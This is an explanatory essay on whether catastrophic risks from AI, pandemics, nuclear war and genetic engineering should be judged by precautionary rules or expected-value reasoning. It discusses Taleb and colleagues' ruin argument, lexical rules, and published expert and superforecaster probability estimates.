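# Precaution or Expected Value? Reasoning About Catastrophic Risks from AI, Pandemics, Nuclear War and Genetic Engineering

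## What is the difference between precautionary and expected-value reasoning?

Precautionary reasoning and expected-value reasoning are two ways of deciding what to do about a possible disaster. Someone who reasons by expected value multiplies how bad the disaster would be by its probability, then weighs the result against the choice's possible benefits. Precautionary reasoning is an umbrella term for any rule that lets a possible disaster determine the choice without weighting it by its probability as expected-value reasoning does. Lawyers and economists have argued over the two for decades in debates about pollution and public health, and the argument now extends to dangers that could end or cripple civilisation, including pandemics, nuclear war, genetic engineering and advanced AI.

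On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a well-known one-sentence statement by AI scientists, company heads and academics from other fields. The signatories held that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and they named pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of the same order. Among the signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award in computer science, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was kept short to "open up discussion".

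A government that agrees with the statement and treats the three dangers alike still has to work out what to do about them. An expected-value reasoner could sign the statement because even a small chance of extinction, multiplied by so large a loss, is a large expected loss, while a precautionary reasoner could sign it because extinction is intolerable and the threat is credible. They would disagree when a regulator has to decide whether to ban a technology, license it, or allow it and fund safety research alongside.

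### Expected value, expected utility and cost–benefit analysis

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For outcomes with values v₁ to vₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ. The rule is to choose the option with the highest sum.

Expected utility has the same form, but uses utility (how much an outcome matters to the person or society concerned) in place of raw value. Economists usually assume that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, so a large loss weighs more than an equally large gain. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her wealth, and she has £100, giving her a utility of 10. A coin toss that would leave her with either £210 or nothing has an expected wealth of £105, more than she has now, but an expected utility of only about 7.2, so she should decline it. Maximising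 expected utility can therefore already involve some caution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites several writers who conclude that this kind of reasoning already includes precaution wherever probabilities are available.

Cost–benefit analysis applies the same reasoning to policy. Analysts list the effects of a proposed rule, price each by asking what people would pay to have it or accept as compensation for putting up with it, weight the prices by probability and add them up. They price human lives and wild places too. US federal agencies must evaluate many of their regulations this way or by cost-effectiveness analysis, in which they set a target and then look for the cheapest way to reach it. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, argues that agencies should extend the practice to the largest dangers. He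 also found no public regulatory assessment that tried to calculate the value of mitigating pandemics or of regulating a hostile general AI, so the method had little track record on these subjects.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is a family of legal and ethical rules that call for action against serious possible harm without waiting for proof. A forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, shaped German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. It was partly a response to bad experiences such as that with asbestos, whose dangers regulators had disregarded because there was no proof that it caused lung disease. By the time they had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

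The standard example of the weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which 172 countries adopted by consensus. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. Expected-value reasoners accept this principle, since they already act on uncertain harms and it still requires measures to be cost-effective. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor Sunstein (2003) calls the weak versions a truism, though one with some use because some people do insist on proof. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until its seriousness was certain.

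The strong form shifts the burden of proof from the regulator, who ordinarily has to show that an activity is dangerous before restricting it, to the activity's proponent, who has to show that it is safe before it can proceed. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature came close to this in stating that activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their possible ill effects. In 1998 a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, explicitly put the burden on the proponent. The president of Friends of the Earth went further before the US Senate in 2002, asking for a bar on risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

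Read literally, that last demand is impossible to meet, because no one can prove a complete absence of danger. Defenders of the strong form mostly ask for less. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, rejects zero-risk standards. In his version, serious threats create a presumption in favour of regulation even under scientific uncertainty, and whoever wants to go ahead has to overcome that presumption. He cites the approval of new medicines in the United States as a working example. The proponent might have to show that there is no substantial risk, or only that the benefits outweigh the risks. The second is a cost–benefit test, as Sachs acknowledges, but the proponent has to supply the evidence and loses if nobody can produce it.

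All these versions have the same three parts: a level of harm, a level of evidence and a remedy. In the economist Alan Randall's formula, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, society should respond with a remedy more potent than R when the evidence for a threat is stronger than E and the threat is more serious than T. Different values of E, T and R give very different rules. The last row below comes from a classification by the legal scholar Richard Stewart, which Sunstein adopts.

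| Version | Level of harm | Level of evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Short of full certainty | Cost-effective measures, without delay |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causal links still unproven | Precautionary measures; proponent bears the burden of proof |
| Sachs, 2011 | Serious threats to health or the environment | Credible, but the nature or extent of the threat is uncertain | Regulation by default, from a warning label to a ban, unless the proponent shows acceptable risk |
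| Stewart's prohibitory version | Substantial harm | Uncertain potential for harm | A ban, unless proponents show no appreciable risk |

Precautionary and expected-value reasoning differ mainly in how a danger's probability affects the decision. In an expected-value calculation, cutting the probability to a tenth cuts the danger's weight to a tenth. A typical precautionary rule applies once a danger passes a plausibility threshold, the minimum credibility a threat must have. A further fall in probability then makes no difference as long as the threat stays credible. The philosopher David Resnik separates plausibility from probability altogether, and allows that a threat may be plausible even if people think it almost impossible. Other versions of precaution are closer to expected-value reasoning. Randall counts likelihood as part of how serious a threat is, and under the European Commission's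 guidance of 2000, precautions should be proportionate and based on an examination of costs and benefits. Much official precaution combines the two approaches in this way.

### Risk, uncertainty and the size of the worst case

Both kinds of reasoning depend on what people know about the danger. Decision theorists use *risk* in a narrow sense, for cases where someone knows the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each, as with a fair die. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, means that the outcomes are known but no probabilities can be assigned to them, as when an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Under *ignorance*, even the list of outcomes is incomplete, as when the urn might contain something other than balls.

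Expected value can't be calculated without probabilities, so how widely it can be used depends on how common Knightian uncertainty is. John Maynard Keynes thought it was common, and in 1937 he gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Milton Friedman replied that people behave as if they had assigned probabilities to everything, whether or not they admit it. Phillips-Robins applies this reply to governments, arguing that a policymaker who does nothing about a danger has in effect placed a bet on it. But the probabilities implied by people's choices may not be well founded. Many real cases also fall between known probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, because experts have some sense of how likely a disaster is but could not defend a precise figure.

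Extreme events also make expected values hard to estimate. Human height has thin tails. The average American man is 5 ft 9, 95% of American men are between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3, and the tallest person on record reached 8 ft 11. Nobody will ever be tall enough to shift the average for a whole country. With a fat tail, extreme events are common enough for one to dominate the total. Phillips-Robins gives the example of US share prices between 1871 and 2021, when the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 was 50.3% and the largest fall 26.4%. A normal distribution with the same average and spread would predict extremes of about 16% and 15%. Pandemics also have fat tails, and the few deadliest have killed more people than all the others combined. An analyst who averages the outbreaks of a quiet century can therefore get the expected loss badly wrong, because the event that matters most may be missing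 from the record.

The worst cases also differ in kind. A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the concern is early extinction. She also includes outcomes that people survive, such as a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a worldwide dictatorship that technology makes permanent. The 2023 statement refers only to extinction, a narrower idea.

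The distinction matters a great deal for expected-value reasoning. If the loss includes the whole future, even a tiny reduction in its probability can plausibly be worth more than almost anything else a government might do. But the size of that loss is disputed. Greaves notes that it depends partly on how one values the lives of people who would otherwise never exist, and that some philosophers doubt whether early extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all.

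### One choice, two sizes of loss

The two kinds of reasoning disagree about the following hypothetical case. A government can permit a technology or refuse it. Permitting it brings a 99.9% chance that society gains 100 units of value and a 0.1% chance that society loses 10,000. Refusing it changes nothing, for a value of 0.

The expected value of permitting is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 99.9 − 10 = 89.9. That is well above 0, so an expected-value reasoner permits. The simplest precautionary rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It uses no probabilities, only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. The worst result of permitting is −10,000 and the worst result of refusing is 0, so a government following maximin refuses.

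If the possible loss rises to 200,000 and nothing else changes, the expected value becomes 99.9 − 200, or about −100, and both reasoners refuse. They agree only when the possible loss exceeds 99,900. Even when the possible loss is a single unit, maximin still means giving up a near-certain gain of 100, which is hard to take seriously. Its defenders, such as the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who draws on John Rawls, therefore confine it to special conditions.

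A precautionary rule can also have a floor. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated one that rules out any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some fixed level. If that level is −5,000, the rule allows the technology that might lose one unit but not the one that might lose 10,000. The two approaches then differ only for losses between 5,000 and 99,900. The size of that range depends on the precautionary rule, though some writers would not use expected value at all for ruin, a loss from which the affected system cannot recover.

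The example also assumes that the 0.1% estimate is correct. With the smaller loss, permitting would become the worse choice only if the true probability were nearly ten times higher, about 0.99%. With the larger loss, permitting would become the better choice if the true probability were just under half the estimate. If nobody has any evidence for the probability, an expected-value reasoner has to use a best guess, while a government applying a strong burden of proof refuses permission until the proponent provides something better than a guess.

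### A danger one can decline and a danger one cannot

In the example, refusing carried no danger. In practice it usually does, and the danger of refusing differs among the four risks. Phillips-Robins sorts catastrophic risks by origin, classing pandemics as natural, nuclear war as human-made, and biological warfare and AI as future risks. For the choice between precaution and expected value, whether anyone is in a position to refrain seems to matter more than origin.

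No one proposes a natural pandemic, so no one carries a burden of proof, and the decision is about how much to spend on defences. Research on dangerous pathogens is different, because a laboratory has to choose to do it. Developers can also choose not to build genetically engineered organisms or advanced AI, so a strong precautionary principle fits these technologies most naturally. Choosing not to build them means losing their benefits, including any protection they might have given against other dangers. Nuclear weapons already exist, and a state changes the chance of war, possibly for the worse, whether it keeps them, gives them up or builds a missile shield, so it is hard to say which of these would count as refraining.

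## Does a risk of total ruin forbid weighing costs against benefits?

Some writers would keep ruin out of the expected-value calculation. The best-known argument for this is *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues. They accept cost–benefit analysis for most decisions. Their principle applies only to *systemic* harm, which spreads through a whole system instead of staying where it began, and only if that harm could end in total and irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. In such cases, whoever proposes the action must show with "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe. Otherwise, Taleb and his colleagues would refuse it, however large or likely its benefits.

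### From an absorbing barrier to infinite harm

The argument starts from the mathematics of gambling and insurance, where ruin is an *absorbing barrier*, a point at which a process stops for good. A gambler can win back a partial loss, but once he has lost everything he has nothing left to bet. Extinction is likewise irreversible for a species.

The authors then argue that small chances of ruin accumulate. If each exposure to a danger carries the same probability of ruin, p, independently of the others, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting ruin somewhere among them is therefore

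1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which approaches 1 as n grows. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the size the authors mention, it rises as follows.

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 6,931 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A society that ran such a risk once a year would have an even chance of ruin after about 6,900 years. If it ran the risk every day, it would reach that point in about 19 years. A single exposure may seem reasonable on its own, but the same reasoning would justify every later one. The authors conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

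So far the argument shows only that repeatedly taking such risks ends badly. To rule out taking even one, the authors turn to the size of the loss. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the whole time it lasts. If a flood destroys a town and people rebuild it in twenty years, the total is finite. Extinction lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, and the authors hold that the possible gains are "necessarily finite". No gain can then offset the loss, so there is no point in weighing the two. On this measure, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is as bad as a one-in-ten chance.

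### Which dangers fall under the principle

To keep the principle from forbidding everything, the authors sort dangers into four quadrants by whether the exposure is local or systemic and whether its tails are thin or fat. The principle applies in only one quadrant.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle |

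The two properties tend to go together. When many events are independent, their variations largely cancel out and the total stays close to what the average would predict. When events depend on one another, one failure can set off others, and a single cascade can dominate the total. The authors cite the financial crash of 2008. Banks had become more dependent on each other during two calm decades, and analysts who relied on data from those decades saw only stability.

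Gelman (2015), a statistician who is sceptical of arguments from the burden of proof, finds this part of the theory useful. He thinks it makes sense to treat car crashes, where deaths are only weakly correlated across a population, differently from an asteroid impact or a global war, which would strike everyone together. It is less clear who should sort risks into these two kinds. Taleb and colleagues hold that the task takes expertise in probability more than in the technology concerned, just as someone working out the odds at roulette does not need to be a carpenter. A reader of Gelman's blog replied that anyone who wants to know whether a particular wheel is fair would benefit from learning how it was built. The reply seems right, because whether a failure can spread from one place to the next depends on facts about the reactor, the crop or the virus.

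Nuclear power shows how much depends on which risks are classed as ruinous. Taleb and his co-authors exclude small-scale nuclear power from the precautionary principle. They argue that a meltdown can do great damage, but the danger is well studied and the damage falls well short of global, so regulators can reasonably weigh costs against benefits. They would apply the principle if the world used nuclear power in large quantities, because they would worry about risks nobody has seen yet. They leave the dividing line to "direct analysis". Resilience's *Ruin is forever*, a commentary on the paper, calls it unclear whether the damaged reactors at Fukushima count as small-scale, since their effects reached the whole world but were small in most places. Taleb disclosed that the main association of US nuclear operators had paid him to lecture on risk in 2011. He and his co-authors do apply the principle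 to genetically modified crops, and three of them applied similar reasoning to the new coronavirus in January 2020.

### Why doubt about a model calls for more caution

The authors argue that where ruin is possible, doubts about a scientific model should make people more careful, although people often cite such doubts as a reason to wait before acting on it. Greater uncertainty about the future makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. Only the bad end of the range contains an absorbing barrier, since a society that has gone extinct cannot benefit from later good luck. Widening the range without changing the average therefore lowers the chance of survival. By the same reasoning, they argue that someone who distrusts climate models should want stricter policies on emissions.

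The effect of extra uncertainty depends on whether the distribution of outcomes has thin or fat tails. In the paper's thin-tailed example, more uncertainty might raise the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, a ten-billionfold increase that still leaves it negligible. In a fat-tailed case, the starting probability is much higher. With one common type of fat tail (a power law with exponent 1), doubling the spread of outcomes roughly doubles the chance of crossing a distant ruin threshold, for example from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500.

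An expected-value reasoner can accept all of this, because a higher chance of ruin means a larger expected loss. The argument doesn't require the harm to be infinite, but it does require more doubt about the proposed action than about the alternative. If people understand the consequences of refusing the action just as poorly, doubt widens the range of possible outcomes there too.

### Removing dangers or adding remedies

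Taleb and colleagues do not think that a threat of ruin justifies every measure against it. They prefer to work *via negativa*, by removing whatever produces or spreads the danger. A government might stop a hazardous activity, or put barriers between parts of a system so that a failure in one cannot reach the rest. They consider new interventions riskier, because the side effects spread through the same poorly understood system and may cause the disaster the intervention was meant to prevent. Their examples are medical treatments, including thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks. Doctors discovered these harms only after many patients had taken the drugs.

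The preference for removal has some merit as a rule of thumb, because someone who stops a recent activity usually returns to conditions that people have already lived through, while someone who adds a remedy creates new ones. But it helps only with dangers that come from something people can stop doing. Forrester (2019), in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, cites the Black Death, a natural pandemic that killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's population, and argues that people should learn to manipulate genes partly to prevent such events. Nor can people stop an asteroid by giving up an activity. Taleb and his coauthors do leave room for interventions that someone has carefully evaluated for global harm, and they place vaccination outside the principle because they see no systemic risk in it. A preference for removal therefore can't settle a case by itself, because someone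 still has to compare the danger of the remedy with the danger of going without it.

### Small risks add up only if they do not shrink fast enough

The formula for accumulation is correct, but it assumes that p stays the same for ever. Suppose instead that people learn from each exposure and the risk halves every time, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, then 1 in 40,000 and so on. The total chance of ruin cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, and that sum is

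0.01% + 0.005% + 0.0025% + … = 0.02%

even if the exposures never end. *Survival Strategies* (2008) expresses the same result as "years at risk". If the risk each year is a fixed fraction b of the risk the year before, an infinite future is about as dangerous as 1/(1 − b) years at the initial risk. For halving, b is 0.5, so the whole future carries the risk of two years.

One example there is a hard drive with an even chance of failing in any year. Each year the owner copies the data to an additional drive and keeps it in a separate place. The data is then lost only if all the drives fail in the same year, and the total risk over all future time equals the risk of relying on a single drive for 1.79 years. The data therefore has about a 29% chance of lasting forever, although any one drive would probably fail within a year or two. This result depends on the drives failing independently. Taleb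 and colleagues hope to achieve the same independence by putting barriers between parts of a system.

In general, eventual ruin is certain only if the probabilities of ruin at each exposure add up to infinity, which they can do even while shrinking. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls to half that on the second exposure, a third on the third, and so on, ruin is still certain eventually, but the cumulative risk reaches 50% only after a number of exposures that is more than 3,000 digits long. So even if a government knows that ruin is eventually certain, it knows little about the risk over any period that matters to it.

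The constant-risk formula can also be too optimistic, if risk grows over time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which each actor has some chance each year of using a technology that would end it. With one set of values, half of such civilisations would be gone after 600 years. If the number of actors grew by 1% a year, that time would fall to about 190 years.

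The people running a risk can partly control whether it rises or falls. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models advanced AI development in which safety research can halve every later hazard. The hazards add up to H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. Its reference scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, or an H of about 1.39. Safety knowledge that halved the hazard from the outset would lower the chance to 50%, and a second halving would lower it to about 29%. Part of the hazard in this model builds up with the time developers spend at each level of capability, so slower research adds to that part unless safety improves in the meantime.

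The accumulation of risk is still a good reason to judge a policy of repeated risks as a whole, since a regulator who approves each exposure separately may never notice the total. But an expected-value reasoner can also do this, by calculating the expected loss from the whole series and weighing it against the benefits.

### Infinite harm attaches to every option

The prohibition now depends only on the claim that the harm is infinite. The authors treat extinction as an infinite loss because it lasts forever, but what people lose is the future they would otherwise have had. As Greaves noted, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. The philosopher John Broome concludes that a finite species on a finite planet can suffer only a finite loss. Taleb later wrote that "humanity should have an infinite duration", a passage quoted in Resilience's *Ruin is forever (revisited)* (2018).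 This is a view about what people should aim for, and it doesn't show that humanity's future is infinite.

Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, take seriously the possibility of an infinite future. But if humanity could last for ever, so could the benefits of a discovery. A slightly better life for everyone, added up over infinite time in the same way as harm, is an infinite gain. The claimed asymmetry between infinite losses and finite gains therefore fails in both cases, because losses and gains are both finite if the future is finite and can both be infinite if it is not.

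The authors also call the harm infinite because, they say, destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, and harm grows without limit as destruction approaches 100%. The first claim is plausible, since people can rebuild after losing a tenth. But harm can grow faster than destruction and still be finite. If it rose with the square of the share destroyed, complete destruction would be a hundred times as bad as losing a tenth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* similarly assumes that N deaths harm society at least N times as much as one death, without making any harm infinite.

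Even if the harm were infinite, the calculation could not guide a choice. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a draft workshop paper, compares arguments of this kind with Pascal's wager, in which any chance of eternal happiness makes it worth trying to believe in God. The philosopher Alan Hájek objects that someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger also has some chance of ending up a believer, so going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value too. Treating extinction as infinitely bad raises the same problem. Burning fossil fuels without limit might end civilisation, but in an example that Rendall takes from Neil Manson, cutting emissions might cause a worldwide depression, which leads to militarist governments and then nuclear war. The second outcome is far less likely than the first, but this makes no difference if extinction is infinitely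 bad, because both policies then have an infinite expected loss.

Refusing a new technology also carries a risk of ruin. Forrester, following the physicist David Deutsch, objects that existing knowledge is full of errors too, some of which may be capable of destroying civilisation. People who stop developing new knowledge keep their existing dangers and lose the means of finding and correcting them. Since every option carries some chance of extinction, we cannot rank the options just by calling any such chance infinitely bad.

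### Putting the chance of catastrophe first

The philosophers Paul Bartha, C. Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel propose a way to repair the rule without treating any loss as infinite. A decision-maker first compares the probability of catastrophe under each option and chooses the option with the lowest. She considers ordinary costs and benefits only if two options tie for lowest. This *lexical* rule, named after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second, can rank a one-in-ten chance of extinction as worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance. Under this rule, there is still no ordinary benefit that can justify a higher risk of ruin.

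The drawback of the lexical rule is that even the smallest difference in risk outweighs every other consideration. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, tests the rule on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Before its test run in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed the lawsuits. Stefánsson thinks CERN and the courts were right, but that nobody could be 100% certain the collider was safe. If Rössler's warning raised anyone's estimate of the danger even slightly, the rule would have required CERN to abandon the collider, however much physicists stood to learn from it.

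A natural response is to ignore risks below some threshold. If the threshold is exact, a tiny increase that carries a risk across it turns an acceptable project into one that no benefit could justify. Stefánsson considers a vague threshold instead, and imagines God offering a government a series of bargains, each with slightly more national income and a very slightly higher chance of human extinction than the last. No single step turns a negligible risk into a serious one, so the government prefers each offer to the one before. After enough steps the risk is plainly serious, and the rule favours the first offer over the final one. The government's preferences then form a cycle, unless at some point the rule permits neither of two neighbouring offers, in which case the government has no permissible choice.

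Stefánsson grants that such cases are artificial and that the lexical rule may still do better in practice than expected value when nobody has reliable figures. That is a fair reason to use it as a rule of thumb, but it does not show that weighing is wrong in principle, which is what Taleb and colleagues set out to prove.

### What a finite loss changes

One of Gelman's readers suggested a simpler way to think about ruin, as the end of any further gains. A society that dies out loses everything it would have gone on to enjoy. That loss may be enormous, but an analyst can still compare it with other losses.

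Suppose a society produces 100 units of value a year, counts every year equally and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending each year. On average it lasts 1,000 years and produces 100,000 units. A new technology would add one unit a year but also increase the annual chance of ruin. If the extra chance is 1 in 10,000, the society lasts about 909 years on average and produces about 91,800 units, so it should refuse the technology. If the extra chance is 1 in a million, the expected total is about 100,900 units, so it should accept. Accepting and refusing have the same expected total when the extra risk is about 1 in 100,000 a year.

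The result favors caution, since a permanent 1% improvement is not worth even an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of ruin. But the answer depends on how large the risk is, how much the technology adds and how long the society would have lasted without it, none of which matters if ruin is infinitely bad.

Economists already make calculations of this kind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assigns zero utility to all time after civilisation ends, and on that basis compares continuing science with pausing it for a year. In a model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the extinction risk that a planner would accept for faster growth from AI depends on her risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Above a certain level of risk aversion, she accepts very little extinction risk, however fast the growth. Below that level, she accepts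 much more, and the amount increases with faster growth. Very large finite losses create their own problems for expected value, but they still allow one risk to be compared with another.

### Do the authors' replies meet these objections?

Taleb and colleagues anticipated the charge that their principle would forbid everything, and they answer several versions of it as fallacies. The "paralysis fallacy" is the argument that nothing is ever totally safe, so the principle would forbid even crossing the road. They reply that a pedestrian can look before crossing, and that one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's. This is a good answer for everyday risks, but it does not help with a choice in which both options carry some risk of extinction, such as Manson's choice over emissions.

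The "Loch Ness fallacy" is the argument that the precautionary principle would require people to act as though the Loch Ness monster existed, since nobody has proved that it doesn't. The authors answer that the principle would not apply even to a real monster, because it could do harm only in Loch Ness. That answer does not work for the black hole that Rössler feared, which would have destroyed the planet. To dismiss that risk, someone has to judge that it is too unlikely.

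The authors make this kind of judgement about the "butterfly" objection, according to which scratching one's nose might set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth. Part of their answer is that small disturbances in a system as large as the Earth seldom grow into large ones. They add that life has survived trillions of small natural variations over three billion years, which puts such risks in the thin-tailed class. CERN's safety reviewers used the same reasoning when they pointed out that nature had already produced collisions like the collider's many times. This evidence is less conclusive than it looks, since nobody would be around to count the variations if one of them had ended life, but it is still some evidence about how probable the disaster is.

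Taleb and colleagues do still rely on probability. They say that some classes of risk are "practically of probability zero", and they are untroubled by a rise from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰. Neither number is zero, so if extinction were infinitely bad, either would be enough to forbid the action. They also write that probability and consequence "should be multiplied together", which is the rule for calculating expected value. They could reply that they are looking at the structure of a danger, such as whether it can spread and whether its tails are fat, without putting a number on it. That is true of much of the theory, but it leaves them with a plausibility threshold rather than a proof that every chance of ruin counts.

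The threshold is also hard to reconcile with their argument about accumulation. If people may ignore a risk because it is tiny, they may ignore the next one for the same reason, and enough tiny risks of the same size will add up to a large one. To avoid this, they have to consider how many exposures there will be and whether the risk is falling, as an expected-value reasoner would. They also need at least a rough idea of the probability, which is difficult to get for a new technology with no record of survival.

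## How likely are these catastrophes, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Many of the probabilities people quote for these dangers come from two sources. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal estimate of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

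Eighty of the participants were experts, some on a particular danger and some on existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Those contests covered events up to about two years ahead, mostly in politics and economics. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Extinction would normally count as a catastrophe too, so the catastrophe figures include it. Ord's category is broader than extinction.

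The table combines Ord's estimates with the tournament's median answers. Those answers come from write-ups by Rose Hadshar (on AI) and Bridget Williams (on pandemics), and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* "Specialists" means experts on the danger in question.

| Danger | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100, specialists | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, specialists | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
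|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | 1.01% (both kinds of pathogen) | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | 1.01% (both kinds of pathogen) | 0.01% |

The pandemic figures are based on less work than the others. The institute feared that written arguments about deadly pathogens might help an attacker, so it kept these questions out of the debates and asked them in separate surveys. Only seven pandemic specialists answered the final survey, compared with 13 specialists on nuclear weapons and about 30 on AI. None of the tournament's 14 questions on biology concerned engineered crops, so pathogens are the only product of genetic engineering in the table.

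Which danger looks worst depends on whether we compare the chances of catastrophe or of extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their median estimate for extinction by their median estimate for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely they thought each kind of catastrophe was to lead to extinction. The result is about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons, 1% for an engineered pandemic and 0.2% for a natural one.

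The smallest estimates seem very imprecise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. But the superforecasters' separate medians for extinction by AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to less than 0.5%. Medians need not add up exactly, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind, but the overall extinction estimate is still more than double that sum.

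### Four months of argument

The participants first made forecasts alone and then joined teams, where they exchanged arguments and wrote down the case for higher and lower estimates. The institute offered money for persuasive reasoning. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on the long-range questions it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method called *reciprocal scoring*.

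In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

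The people who were best at predicting others' answers, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, tended to give lower probabilities for every danger. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median for AI extinction was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. High scores may not make these people's forecasts more trustworthy, because superforecasters outscored experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had often discussed forecasts with one another.

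The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for the questions that divided them. The "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. A median taken across two camps this far apart may describe nobody's opinion, and it depends heavily on how many people the organisers recruit from each camp. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement.

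The form of the question can matter even more. In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, produced estimates of the chance of extinction about a million times lower than asking for percentages did. One of its staff expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but even a small part of the effect would matter for an estimate as low as 0.01%.

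### Where the numbers come from

Natural pandemics have a historical record. Williams reports that the forecasting teams counted past outbreaks that killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, and usually put the rate between 0.1% and 0.5% a year. The most common figures were 0.3% to 0.35%. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic in the 78 years from the tournament to 2100 is

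1 − (1 − 0.003)⁷⁸ ≈ 21%

and at 0.35% it is about 24%. Most forecasters then went lower, because they thought vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance had made the world safer than its history. They also had to set this against faster travel and ageing populations. Someone who wants the chance of a pandemic ten times as deadly, or of one that kills everybody, has to extrapolate further into a fat tail, with fewer and fewer cases to go on.

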